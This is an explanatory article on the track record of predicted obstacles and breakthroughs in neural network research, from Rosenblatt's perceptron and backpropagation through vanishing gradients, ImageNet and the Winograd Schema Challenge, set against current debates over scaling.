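# Predicted Breakthroughs in Neural Network Research: The Historical Track Record

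## What is claimed about obstacles to neural networks?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. A training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers until the program's outputs fit the examples. The US Navy demonstrated an early network, Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, in 1958, and networks of the same general kind now translate text, recognise images and run chatbots. Over those seven decades, critics and often the researchers themselves have named things that neural networks could not do, and many of those limits are gone. People who expect fast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) treat this history as a reason to think that today's limits will soon go too. Others think the same history shows that the field keeps promising too much.

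### How a network works

The basic unit of a neural network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results with a constant, and passes the total through a fixed function: output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b). Units sit in layers, and each layer feeds the next. "Deep learning" means using networks with many layers.

The weights usually start as random numbers. During training, a program runs an example through the network, measures the error E between the output and the right answer, and works out for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower E. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error: new w = old w − η × ∂E/∂w, where η is a small step size and ∂E/∂w is the slope of the error with respect to that weight. The program repeats this over very many examples. Backpropagation, which a 1986 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues popularised,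 is the standard way to calculate these slopes through many layers.

A large language model is a deep network trained to predict the next "token" (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its first stage of training, called pre-training, usually uses huge amounts of unlabelled text. Later stages adapt it to conversation, programming or other work. Scaling means training larger networks on more data with more computing power, while keeping the method largely the same. Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Researchers disagree about whether next-token prediction plus scaling is enough for human-like intelligence. The Decoder reports a debate in which Adam Brown of Google DeepMind defended the approach and Yann LeCun, one of the founders of deep learning, called it a dead end.

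### The claim and the people who make it

In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a February 2026 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued against a recent version of the claim. He granted that AI companies would probably solve continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job as a new employee does. But he said that a couple of years earlier people had not been talking about continual learning at all, and that they noticed the gap only when models that could converse well and answer expert questions turned out less useful than expected. He suggested that once this gap closes, people will find another ability that human work relies on and models lack, and that there may be more after it.

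Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which builds large language models, replied that continual learning might not be a barrier. People in machine learning keep naming barriers, he said, that end up "dissolving within the big blob of compute" (computing power). Critics used to say that models handled syntax but missed meaning, that they had only statistical correlations, and that they could not reason. Then models became very good at code and mathematics. He also conceded that "some of them are real". He gave the need for data as an example and said continual learning might be another.

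Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who now runs an investment firm focused on AI, left less room for exceptions. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* quotes the long essay he published in June 2024. In it he writes that year after year, sceptics have said deep learning would not manage some task and "have been quickly proven wrong", so "you should never bet against deep learning". He adds that the field is running out of benchmarks. Yet he also warns that a shortage of internet text could soon cause serious bottlenecks for pre-training, which is the kind of obstacle he otherwise dismisses.

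In 2022 LeCun, then at Meta, similarly told VentureBeat that obstacles were "being cleared at an incredible speed" and that progress was "accelerating, if anything". He pointed to language understanding, translation and image generation as examples. He was answering critics such as the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had written that deep learning was hitting a wall. But LeCun said in the same interview that not all the solutions to the remaining obstacles were known, and he disagreed with people who thought bigger models would be enough.

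### The opposite reading of the same history

By 2026 LeCun sounded more pessimistic. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he said on April 1 that over 70 years AI had "always been much harder than we thought", and that he dismissed the idea that language models would reach human-level intelligence. His tone has changed more than his position, since he already doubted in 2022 that size alone would be enough. Every side has a financial interest. Amodei's company sells language models, Aschenbrenner invests in AI, and LeCun's start-up has raised over $1 billion to build an alternative.

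In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues more fully that AI has been oversold. She describes a cycle in which apparent breakthroughs bring confident predictions and heavy funding, then progress stalls and funders withdraw. Her examples range from a 1958 newspaper report that the Navy expected the perceptron's successors to walk, talk and be conscious, to Elon Musk's 2019 promise of over a million fully self-driving cars within a year.

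For the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, Luke Muehlhauser checked many early AI predictions against the original sources. Muehlhauser (2016) found that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that the wave of hype in the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", programs built from hand-written rules for narrow commercial jobs. Some of the famous quotations are disputed or leave out qualifications. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, denied telling *Life* magazine in 1970 that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years off. Herbert Simon did write in 1960 that machines would be capable of any human work within twenty years, but the same passage lists kinds of work in which people would keep an economic advantage. Other predictions were made as reported, including Minsky's 1967 statement that the problem of AI would be substantially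 solved within a generation.

This record is also hard to use against neural networks because part of it concerns a rival approach. Simon's optimism, and much of the optimism of the 1960s, was about programs that manipulate symbols by logical rules. The perceptron and the self-driving car belong to the history of neural networks, but expert systems do not. Short retellings can obscure this difference. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*, for example, moves from Rosenblatt to Minsky to the funding cuts of the 1970s within a few sentences, and a reader could easily conclude that one technology failed throughout.

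The two readings also conflict less than they seem to. Amodei and Aschenbrenner count statements that a network cannot do something, while Mitchell counts statements that a machine will do something by a certain time. Both readings could be right if networks eventually did everything sceptics said they could not, but later than researchers in the field had predicted.

### Four claims in one

The optimists' argument packs together four claims, and each could be true or false without the others:

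1. Stated obstacles to neural networks fall.
2. They fall soon after someone states them.
3. New methods remove them.
4. So the next obstacle will fall too.

For instance, researchers might overcome every obstacle but take thirty years on each. They might overcome obstacles quickly because computers got cheaper, without any new ideas. Or their record so far might be excellent but a poor guide to the remaining obstacles, if they dealt with the easier ones first.

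Amodei's version conflicts with the claim about new methods. In a 2017 document, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", he argued that cleverness and new techniques do not matter very much, and he told Patel that he still holds this view. He listed seven things that do matter: computing power, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that keeps working as training grows, and two factors related to numerical stability. On this view, a barrier "dissolves" because the same methods are applied at a larger scale.

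The depth of the conflict depends on what counts as a method. Researchers had to find an objective that scales and a way to keep a very large network's numbers from growing uncontrollably during training. Companies have also added a stage of reinforcement learning after pre-training, in which the system earns a reward for reaching a goal, such as a correct answer in a mathematics contest. Amodei regards this as the same phenomenon as in pre-training, because results improve log-linearly, with each tenfold increase in training adding roughly the same gain. A historian could as reasonably call it a new method, and score the obstacles it removed as ones overcome by a new method.

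Aschenbrenner gives methods a much larger share. In his estimate, as described by Dubach (2026) in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, training compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of about 3.2, and better algorithms contribute another half, so "effective compute" grows about tenfold a year. Aschenbrenner adds further gains from what he calls "unhobbling", such as training on human ratings of a model's answers, having the model write out intermediate steps, and surrounding it with software that helps it carry out tasks. LeCun puts even more weight on new methods. He says in *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), that the field needs a few conceptual breakthroughs and that scaling up what exists will not be enough.

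So these three cannot be counted together as evidence for one claim. The difference also matters for prediction. If computing power removes obstacles, the date when the next one is removed depends on chips, electricity, money and data, which trend lines can predict at least roughly. If obstacles are removed by new ideas, the date depends on something nobody has thought of yet.

Patel objects to the inference from past to future, and his objection holds even if the rest of the optimists' history is right. A list of stated obstacles leaves out any that nobody has noticed, even if every obstacle on the list has been overcome. Amodei's best answer was to consider a whole occupation instead of separate abilities. If models can do all of software engineering, including setting the technical direction, then they aren't missing any undiscovered ability that the job requires. He expected models to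 reach that point within a year or two. Patel observed that doing all that might already require general human-level intelligence, in which case the example assumes much of what it is meant to support.

Amodei does not treat the history as proof. He gave about a 90% chance that AI would equal "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. Part of his remaining doubt was about disruptions such as an invasion of Taiwan, and part was about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars.

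### What would count as an obstacle, and as its removal

Testing the four claims requires stricter definitions than the debate normally uses. Here, an obstacle is a limit on what neural networks can do, or on how people can train them, that someone stated in a dated publication before anyone knew the outcome. Marcus's complaint to VentureBeat in 2022, that the field was "fairly stuck" on common sense and on reasoning about the physical world, qualifies. The barriers that Amodei said had dissolved do not qualify as he described them, because he gave no names or dates. They may well be genuine, but measuring how long each one lasted requires finding the original statements. Memory is a poor substitute for those statements because it is subject to hindsight bias and survivorship bias.

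A predicted breakthrough is a new method or capability that someone said would arrive. Hinton predicted one in 2022, when he told VentureBeat that researchers would find alternatives to backpropagation that run on analog hardware. He set no deadline, so it is hard to say when his prediction would count as wrong. Musk predicted a million self-driving cars by a set date, and that did not happen.

People can also easily confuse an obstacle with the test used to measure it. Mitchell points out that researchers name benchmarks after the skills they hope to measure, such as reading comprehension or language understanding. By 2021 machines had beaten the human scores on several of these, partly by exploiting statistical shortcuts in the questions, but were still far from having the general skills. Three years before the 2026 interview, Amodei had predicted to Patel that systems would soon be hard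 to tell from a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. Patel agreed that this had come true but was dissatisfied, because he had assumed that any system able to do it could also automate large parts of office work. Sceptics can also be tempted to name a test and then, once a machine passes it, say that the test never mattered. The fair way to judge either side is by what the person wrote at the time.

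Removal, finally, is the point at which an obstacle no longer limits ordinary work, and it can come long after the first paper to propose a remedy. In image recognition, for example, LeCun developed convolutional networks, a design suited to images, at Bell Labs in the late 1980s, and banks came to use them to read cheques. Then, as IEEE Spectrum's *Facebook AI Director Yann LeCun on His Quest to Unleash Deep Learning* recounts, neural networks fell out of favour from the mid-1990s until the late 2000s. In 2012 a convolutional network won the ImageNet contest, a benchmark of labelled photographs, by a wide margin, and by Hinton's account nearly all computer vision research had switched to neural networks by 2013. LeCun says that an idea can take five, ten, twenty or thirty years to become an industry, and that deep learning was such a case. The change took more than two decades from the late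 1980s, though someone who counts from 2012 will remember it as sudden.

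## How long did the early obstacles last, and what removed them?

Researchers took about twenty years or more to overcome each of the first two major obstacles to neural networks. In the 1960s they could train only a single layer of weights. In the 1980s they learned to train two or three layers, but then found that the same procedure worked badly on networks with ten. Both times, somebody had published a usable remedy years before most of the field adopted one. The convolutional network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 marks the end of the second delay.

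### What the press heard in 1958

The Office of Naval Research, which paid for Rosenblatt's work, presented the perceptron to reporters in Washington in July 1958. The machine did not exist yet, so an IBM 704 computer simulated it. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), a thesis that draws on interviews with many of the people involved, reproduces the *New York Times* report. According to the newspaper, the simulated perceptron had learned to tell whether a square was on the left or the right of its visual field, and it got 97 of 100 trials right. The newspaper reported the famous expectation that a successor would walk, talk and be conscious, as well as some more concrete predictions. It said that later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names, and that reading printed pages and handwritten letters and recognising spoken commands were within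 reach. Rosenblatt said that instant translation of speech was one further, difficult step away.

Rosenblatt was more careful in his own article from that summer. He wrote that a perceptron could in principle read print and handwriting and respond to spoken commands, and that translation was one stage beyond what then seemed attainable (Rosenblatt, 1958). But he also warned that practical applications would not come in the immediate future, that the parts had to become far cheaper, and that the next stage might take two years or ten. The Office of Naval Research's *Digital Computer Newsletter* (1958) boldly announced a system that could recognise its surroundings "without any human training or control", but its item on the perceptron did not mention walking or consciousness. It is unclear who first mentioned those to the reporters. Rosenblatt later complained that the popular press had behaved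 like "a pack of happy bloodhounds". Since he set no deadlines, nobody can score his predictions as late.

The demonstration was also less impressive than it sounded. A perceptron grouped images by how many of the same light sensors they covered, not by their shape. Two identical squares in different corners of the field covered none of the same sensors, so the machine needed examples of squares and circles in many positions to separate the two shapes. Rosenblatt calculated that a perceptron with two sets of 100 internal units, after seeing 100 squares and 100 circles, would classify a new square or circle correctly with a probability of 0.85.

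### Why one layer is not enough

The finished machine, the Mark I, had 400 light sensors, 512 internal "association units" and eight output units. Fixed and mostly random wires ran from the sensors to the association units. Only the weights between the association units and the output units could change, which is why people call it a single-layer network. Its training rule was simple:

new w = old w + η(t − o)x

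Here t is the output the trainer wants (0 or 1), o is the unit's actual output, x is the signal arriving on that connection, and η is again the step size. If the output is right, t − o is zero and the weights stay the same. In 1960 Rosenblatt published a proof that if any setting of the adjustable weights performs a task, this rule will find one in a finite number of steps.

For some very simple tasks, no such setting exists. The standard example is exclusive-or. A unit receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Suppose that it outputs 1 whenever w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is greater than zero, and 0 otherwise. The four possible inputs then impose four conditions:

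- For inputs 0 and 0, the output must be 0, so b ≤ 0.
- For inputs 1 and 0, the output must be 1, so w₁ + b > 0.
- For inputs 0 and 1, the output must be 1, so w₂ + b > 0.
- For inputs 1 and 1, the output must be 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0.

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, or w₁ + w₂ + b > −b. Since b is zero or negative, −b is zero or positive, so w₁ + w₂ + b must be greater than zero. That contradicts the last condition, so no weights work. On a graph, the four inputs are the corners of a square, and the unit can only divide them with a straight line. The two corners that need a 1 are diagonally opposite, and no straight line separates them from the other two.

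One extra unit between the inputs and the output, called a "hidden" unit, solves the problem. In Olazaran's example, the hidden unit receives both inputs with weight 1 and switches on when their sum exceeds 1.5. The output unit also receives both inputs with weight 1, plus the hidden unit's signal with weight −2, and switches on when its total exceeds 0.5.

| Inputs | Hidden unit | Total at the output unit | Output |
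|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | off | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | off | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | off | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | on | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

Researchers had recognized the obstacle by 1961, eight years before the book that made it famous. In a review that year, J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or to illustrate the limits of a single layer. He pointed out that several layers could compute any logical function, but that nobody had found a general way to train the layers in between. Rosenblatt included the same difficulty in a list of fifteen open problems in 1962.

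### What Minsky and Papert proved, and what they guessed

Marvin Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert, both at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published *Perceptrons* in 1969. They asked how much of an image each association unit needed as input for a perceptron to do a given task. They defined a perceptron's "order" as the largest number of sensors connected to any one association unit. A low-order perceptron reaches its answer by combining many small, local observations, which was the attraction of the design.

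One of their test tasks was parity, which means deciding whether the number of lit sensors is odd or even. With two sensors, this is exclusive-or. They proved that at least one association unit must take input from every sensor, however large the image. Another task was connectedness, which means deciding whether the lit sensors form a single piece. Here the number of sensors that some unit must take input from grows without limit as the image grows. They calculated that for an image of 100 by 100 points, some units must each take input from many hundreds of points. Ordinary computer programs could do both tasks with short, simple procedures.

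They also considered perceptrons in which each unit sees only a small patch, and applied the exclusive-or argument on a larger scale. A long figure can be drawn in two pieces, with its ends too far apart for any unit to see both, so that changing either end alone joins the pieces but changing both leaves the figure in two pieces again. The output unit's total for the original figure, S, must be zero or less because the figure is not connected. Changing the left end adds L to the total and changing the right end adds R. Either change alone connects the figure, so S + L and S + R must both be greater than zero, which means L and R are positive. Since no unit sees both ends, changing both gives a total of S + L + R. This is also greater than zero, so the perceptron wrongly classifies the last figure as connected.

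These theorems still hold, however much data or computing power is available. Later researchers overcame a different obstacle, the difficulty of training more than one layer, which Hawkins had described. Minsky and Papert had no theorem about this, only an "intuitive judgement that the extension [to many layers] is sterile". They added that confirming or rejecting this judgement was an important research problem, and that somebody might yet discover a powerful convergence theorem.

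David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, replied that people cannot see parity or connectedness at a glance either, so a model of human perception need not do so. His reply was partly fair, but the weakness was real, since Rosenblatt himself had listed telling a figure from its background among the "most baffling impediments" to progress. Historians dispute how much the book turned people away from neural networks. Two of the three main American groups had already left the subject by the mid-1960s. Bernard Widrow, who led the one at Stanford University, told Olazaran that his group stopped mainly because it had tried repeatedly to train several layers and never succeeded.

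### Backpropagation

Rosenblatt's rule requires a correct output for each unit. The trainer supplies this for the output units, but nobody knows what the hidden units should have done. When the final output is wrong, the rule can't determine which hidden weights caused the error or in which direction to change each one. Minsky had named this the credit assignment problem in 1963, as Schmidhuber notes in *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014).

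Part of the trouble was that early units jumped from 0 to 1 at a threshold. A small change in a hidden weight usually leaves such a unit's output unchanged, so there is no sign of whether the change helped. Rosenblatt described a "back-propagating" correction procedure in 1962, but he had no theory of how a network with several adjustable layers would perform. Replacing the jump with a smooth curve makes it practical to calculate the effect of a small weight change. The usual choice was the logistic function, o = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the unit's weighted sum. Its slope is o(1 − o).

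With smooth units, the chain rule of calculus gives the following procedure:

1. Run an example forward through the network and record every unit's output.
2. For each output unit k, calculate an error signal δₖ = oₖ(1 − oₖ)(tₖ − oₖ).
3. For each hidden unit j, add up the error signals of the units that it feeds, each multiplied by the connecting weight, and multiply the total by the hidden unit's own slope: δⱼ = oⱼ(1 − oⱼ) × Σₖ wₖⱼδₖ.
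4. Change each weight in proportion to the error signal at its far end and the activity at its near end: Δwⱼᵢ = ηδⱼoᵢ.

Suppose an output unit gives 0.8 when the right answer is 0. Its error signal is 0.8 × 0.2 × (−0.8) = −0.128. If a hidden unit with an output of 0.5 connects to it through a weight of 2, the hidden unit's error signal is 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 × (−0.128) = −0.064. This signal is negative because the hidden unit was pushing up an output that was already too high, so the weights leading into the hidden unit from active inputs should fall.

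The backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward pass. Without it, a programmer could still find each slope by changing one weight slightly at a time and running the network again, but a network with a million weights would need a million runs for every training step. Backpropagation rescued multilayer networks without the convergence theorem that Minsky and Papert had thought might do so. It has no guarantee like Rosenblatt's, and training can settle on a solution that is better than those near it but not the best.

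### A method that people kept inventing

Control engineers were using closely related calculations by the 1960s. Schmidhuber also points to the Soviet researcher Alexey Ivakhnenko's "group method of data handling", which in 1965 trained networks with several layers by fitting one layer after another. It had little influence on the American groups. In 1970 Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, set out the efficient general form of the backward calculation in his master's thesis on how rounding errors build up in computer programs. He wrote the thesis in Finnish and never published it. The essay *backstory of backpropagation* concludes that he has "priority but no paternity".

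As a doctoral student at Harvard, Paul Werbos wanted to train neural networks with backpropagation. He told Olazaran that he took the idea to Minsky in 1970 or 1971 and that Minsky called it unpromising. Minsky remembered Werbos and told Olazaran that he had thought the method impractical because it converged slowly and was likely to get stuck. Werbos's examiners also doubted the work, and his 1974 thesis applied the method to forecasting nationalism. He discussed networks explicitly in a conference paper published in 1982. David Parker and Yann LeCun separately arrived at similar methods by 1985.

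David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the version of backpropagation that spread in 1986. Hinton does not claim to have invented the method. In a statement quoted by Synced (2020), he said that Rumelhart had come up with it independently, long after people in other fields had. Hinton did claim to have clearly demonstrated that it could "learn interesting internal representations", and said that this made it popular. That was a real contribution, because the 1986 work showed networks whose hidden units had visibly learned something. Linnainmaa's earlier algorithm did not involve networks, and few people had paid attention to Werbos's proposal.

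Papert wrote in 1988 that the influential new examples all ran on small computers and that researchers could easily have done them in 1970. Minsky told Olazaran that the machines of 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive, since training typically took 100,000 repetitions. For the smallest examples, Papert seems right by rough arithmetic. The exclusive-or network above has seven adjustable numbers, so 100,000 repetitions would take roughly ten million arithmetic operations. Even the IBM 704 used in the 1958 demonstration, at several thousand multiplications a second, would have needed about an hour.

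The cost of computing mattered more for larger experiments and for how many people could afford to try things. According to Schmidhuber's *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"*, computers in 1986 were 10,000 times faster per dollar than those of the 1960s. Cheaper computing probably did more to spread the method than to make it possible. By Olazaran's account, researchers were using it on a great variety of problems by the late 1980s, so most of the delay came before the 1986 paper, and adoption took only two or three years after it.

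### Why ten layers were harder than two

Researchers had success with networks of one or two hidden layers, but Schmidhuber writes that by the late 1980s people had found deep networks difficult to train in practice. Sepp Hochreiter, then his student, worked out the reason in a 1991 thesis written in German. Yoshua Bengio, Patrice Simard and Paolo Frasconi published an analysis in English in 1994.

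The cause is visible in step 3 of the procedure above. Each time the error signal moves back one layer, the calculation multiplies it by a weight and by the slope o(1 − o). That slope is always small. Rewriting it as o(1 − o) = ¼ − (o − ½)² shows that it can never exceed 0.25, and that it reaches 0.25 only when the unit's output is exactly one half. In a chain with one unit per layer, the signal that arrives after ten layers is therefore

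δ(early) = δ(late) × (w₁s₁) × (w₂s₂) × … × (w₁₀s₁₀), where every slope s is at most 0.25.

If the weights are about 1 in size, the product is at most 0.25¹⁰, or about one in a million. Even in this best case, the early layers receive a signal about a million times weaker than the late ones, so they learn about a million times more slowly. If the units' outputs are near 0.9, each slope is 0.09 and the product is about 3 in 100 billion. The early layers then stay close to their random starting values, and the later layers must learn from the output of those nearly random layers.

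Larger weights do not reliably fix this. A weight of 4 would cancel a slope of 0.25, but large weights tend to push a unit's output towards 0 or 1, where the slope is close to zero. If the weights are large and the slopes stay high, the product grows. A factor of 1.25 per layer becomes about 5 billion over a hundred layers. Real networks have many units per layer, so a matrix of weights replaces the single weight, but repeated multiplication has the same effect.

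The problem is worse in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and feed their own state back in at every step. A hundred-word passage puts a hundred steps between the first word and the last. Bengio and his co-authors proved that a recurrent network of the usual kind can hold on to information reliably in the presence of noise only under conditions in which the error signal shrinks with time. The same conditions that let a network remember for long therefore made it harder for the network to learn what to remember.

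The factor of a million is specific to the logistic function. Many researchers preferred the hyperbolic tangent, a similar curve whose slope can reach 1, so the decay is milder. LeCun was already training convolutional networks of several layers with backpropagation in 1989, but training became steeply and unpredictably harder with each added layer.

### A memory cell for sequences

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published a remedy for recurrent networks in 1997, the long short-term memory or LSTM. At its centre is a cell whose contents c carry over from one step to the next by simple addition:

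cₜ = cₜ₋₁ + iₜgₜ

Here g is the new information and i is a "gate", a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of it enters the cell. A second gate controls how much the cell affects the rest of the network. Training adjusts both gates. Because the old contents enter the sum unchanged, the slope of cₜ with respect to cₜ₋₁ is exactly 1, and the slope across a hundred steps is also 1. Over the same hundred steps, an ordinary logistic unit with a weight of 1 would pass back at most 0.25¹⁰⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber reported learning across gaps of more than 1,000 steps. A later version adds a "forget gate", which multiplies the old contents by a number that can stay close to 1 to keep them or drop to 0 to clear the cell.

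The LSTM was a sound idea, but it took a long time to reach ordinary use. In his 2014 survey, Schmidhuber dates the first official competition wins by recurrent networks to 2009 and counts the LSTM among the methods that were then successful. His judgement needs some caution because the LSTM is his own invention, and he warns that familiarity with his group's work may have biased the survey. The original LSTM also addressed only half of the problem, since it helped with long sequences but not with passing a photograph through ten separate layers.

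### The celebrated remedy of 2006

For ordinary layered networks, the first remedy to attract wide attention came from Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh in 2006. They trained the network layer by layer, which avoided sending an error signal through many layers at the start. The first layer learned to capture regularities in the raw data, without any labels. They then fixed that layer, trained a second layer on its outputs in the same way, and repeated the process for the layers above. A final stage adjusted the whole network with labelled examples. By then the early layers already detected something useful, so the weakness of the signal reaching them mattered less. On MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, the resulting network misread 1.25% of the test images. Schmidhuber had built a stack of recurrent networks on a related principle in 1991.

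People in the field came to describe 2006 as the year deep learning revived. In a 2015 review in *Nature*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton date the renewed interest in deep networks to that year's work on pre-training. But they concede that once deep learning was back in favour, pre-training turned out to be necessary only for small datasets.

Evidence that deep networks could do without pre-training came quickly. In 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Schmidhuber's institute trained networks of up to six layers on MNIST with plain backpropagation and no pre-training. They used distorted copies of the images as extra data and ran the program on a graphics processor, a chip designed for video games, which does many simple calculations at once. Their error was 0.35%. In 2011 Xavier Glorot, Antoine Bordes and Bengio found that a different kind of unit allowed deep networks to do as well without pre-training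 as with it, if they had enough labelled data. The network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 was also trained without pre-training. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton wrote that they left it out to simplify their experiments, although they expected it to help.

Dating the solution to 2006 therefore credits a method that the field soon stopped using for this purpose. The method may have helped morale more than it helped technically, because it persuaded people that deep networks were worth another try. The pre-training of today's language models shares its name and its use of unlabelled data, but trains all the layers together by backpropagation and relies on other techniques to preserve the error signal.

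### Simpler units and better starting weights

The techniques that replaced it are very simple. A rectified unit outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Its slope is 1 whenever it is active, so even if a signal passes back through ten active units, their slopes do not weaken it. Inactive units block the signal, but in a large network enough paths stay open. The function was decades old when Vinod Nair and Hinton brought it to wider notice in 2010. In one test by Krizhevsky and his colleagues, a small convolutional network with rectified units reached a given training error six times faster than the same network with hyperbolic tangents.

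The weights still multiply the signal, so their starting size matters. When a unit adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a random weight, the variance of the total is roughly n times the variance of the weights times the variance of the inputs. With 1,000 inputs and weights with a standard deviation of 0.01, each layer multiplies the variance by 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1, so after ten layers the signal's standard deviation is 100,000 times smaller. If the weights instead have a variance of 1/n, the factor is 1 and the signal keeps its size. The same reasoning applies to the error signal travelling backward, except that n is then the number of units that each unit feeds. In 2010 Glorot and Bengio proposed a compromise between the two, a variance of 2/(n_in + n_out). Later researchers adjusted the formula for rectified units, which output zero about half the time.

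### 2012, and what came after

In the 2012 ImageNet contest, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as correct if the right category was among the program's five best guesses. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton's neural network won with an error rate of 15.3%. The runner-up, which was not a neural network, had an error rate of 26.2%. The winning network had about 60 million adjustable weights in eight layers. Krizhevsky and his colleagues trained it on 1.2 million labelled photographs for five to six days, using two graphics processors made for gaming.

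MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017) says that Hinton showed in 1986 that backpropagation could train deep networks, but that computers took another 26 years to become powerful enough to exploit the discovery. Cireşan's work on handwritten digits partly supports this account. His networks used the old hyperbolic tangent, and he overcame slow learning largely by doing much more training on faster hardware. But the article omits the vanishing gradient, and with it the rectified units that the 2012 network relied on. It also omits the large collection of photographs used to train that network. With 60 million weights, the network could have simply memorised a collection the size of MNIST, which has 60,000 training images.

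In 2015 Kaiming He and three colleagues at Microsoft showed that a plain network of 56 layers did worse than one of 20, even on its own training data. They fixed this by adding a shortcut around each small group of layers. If the group computes F(x), the network passes on x + F(x), whose slope is 1 + F′(x). However many of these slopes are multiplied together, there is always one path along which the signal goes back unchanged, much as it does in an LSTM's cell. With these residual connections they trained a network of 152 layers and won that year's ImageNet contest. They doubted that vanishing gradients had caused the plain network's poor results, because they had already used other techniques to keep its signals from vanishing.

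Their case is also hard to count, because the clearest statement of the problem appeared in the same paper that solved it, which would mean the obstacle lasted no time at all. Including such cases would make obstacles look very short-lived, so the definition used here excludes them. The table therefore treats 2012 as the end of the obstacle for layered networks. It lists sequences separately because a different remedy dealt with them at a different time. The years of removal are judgements, and another historian could move them by a few years.

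| Obstacle | Year stated | First remedy | Year of removal | Role of faster computers and larger datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training more than one layer of weights | 1961 (Hawkins); repeated in 1969 (Minsky and Papert) | Layer-by-layer fitting, 1965; backpropagation in general form, 1970 | Late 1980s, at least 25 years after Hawkins | Small for the method itself, since 1960s machines could have run the simplest examples. Cheaper computers helped it to spread. |
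| Learning across long sequences | 1991 (Hochreiter) | A pre-trained stack of recurrent networks, 1991; the LSTM, 1997 | Between 2009 and 2014, about 20 years | Moderate. The LSTM's design was essential, but its wide success came after more than a decade of faster hardware. |
| Training around ten separate layers | 1991 (Hochreiter) | Layer-by-layer pre-training, 2006 | 2012, after 21 years | Large. Graphics processors and 1.2 million labelled photographs mattered alongside rectified units. |

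## Which objections to deep learning fell within a few years?

Some objections to deep learning since 2012 have fallen much faster than the early obstacles did. Four are documented well enough to time: a test of common sense, the charge that networks cannot recombine what they have learned, a bet about drawing pictures on request, and repeated forecasts that progress was about to end. The time each took to fall ranges from under three years to more than thirty, partly because people disagree about whose statement to count from.

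### Winograd schemas

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of machine understanding that he thought would be harder to game than Turing's imitation game. He named it after an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis, and in 2012 he published a fuller case for it with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern. Its best-known sentence is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large." Readers know at once that "it" means the trophy, and that it would mean the suitcase if "large" were "small". The grammar is identical in both versions, so Levesque reasoned that a program would have to know something about objects and containers to get both right.

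Using pairs also prevents a program from scoring well with a simple rule. The examiner picks one sentence of each pair at random, so a program that always chooses the nearer noun will be right only half the time. Levesque excluded pairs that word association could settle, such as one about a racing car passing a school bus because it was going so fast. People score around 95%, compared with 50% for guessing.

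According to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), the organisers ran the challenge as a competition only once, in 2016. The best of six programs got 58% on a preliminary set of 60 pronoun questions. Most of the others relied on hand-written knowledge that covered only the published examples, and did no better than chance. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance score on the original sentences to 2018, at 57.1%. Scores then rose to 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November. So the test lasted nine years from Levesque's proposal, or seven from the 2012 paper, and nearly all the progress came in the last two years.

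The successful programs worked because they were built on pre-trained language models, which their builders trained further on similar pronoun problems. For the 90.1% result, Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues paid online workers to write most of a collection of about 44,000 such problems.

Kocijan built the 72.5% system as a graduate student, and his co-authors include Davis and Morgenstern, who helped to create the test, and the deep learning critic Gary Marcus. They accept that machines have beaten the test but deny, for several reasons, that this showed common sense. Other researchers found that word association could answer 37 of the standard 273 sentences after all. In one of these, a tree has crashed through a roof and "it" needs repairing, and people repair roofs much more often than trees. A program that got those 37 right and guessed at random on the rest would score about 57%, almost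 exactly the 2018 result, but this kind of association cannot explain a score of 90%.

Yanai Elazar and colleagues raised a more serious complaint, that lax scoring, leftover patterns in the sentences, and knowledge leaked from the training text had inflated the models' scores. When they corrected for these, the scores dropped significantly. Kocijan and colleagues add that a model trained to resolve pronouns may apply the fact that small things fit into large containers only when resolving a pronoun. A person can also use it to pack a suitcase or follow a story. The test's designers now say they were mistaken to assume that machines would have to solve the problem as people do.

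This objection doesn't move the goalposts, because Douglas Hofstadter had already made it in February 2011. He wrote to Davis that the challenge would attract clever tricks for this one kind of sentence and leave understanding unsolved. Two months later, Eduard Hovy told Morgenstern that a smart graduate student could probably crack it. No program had come close to passing the test at the time.

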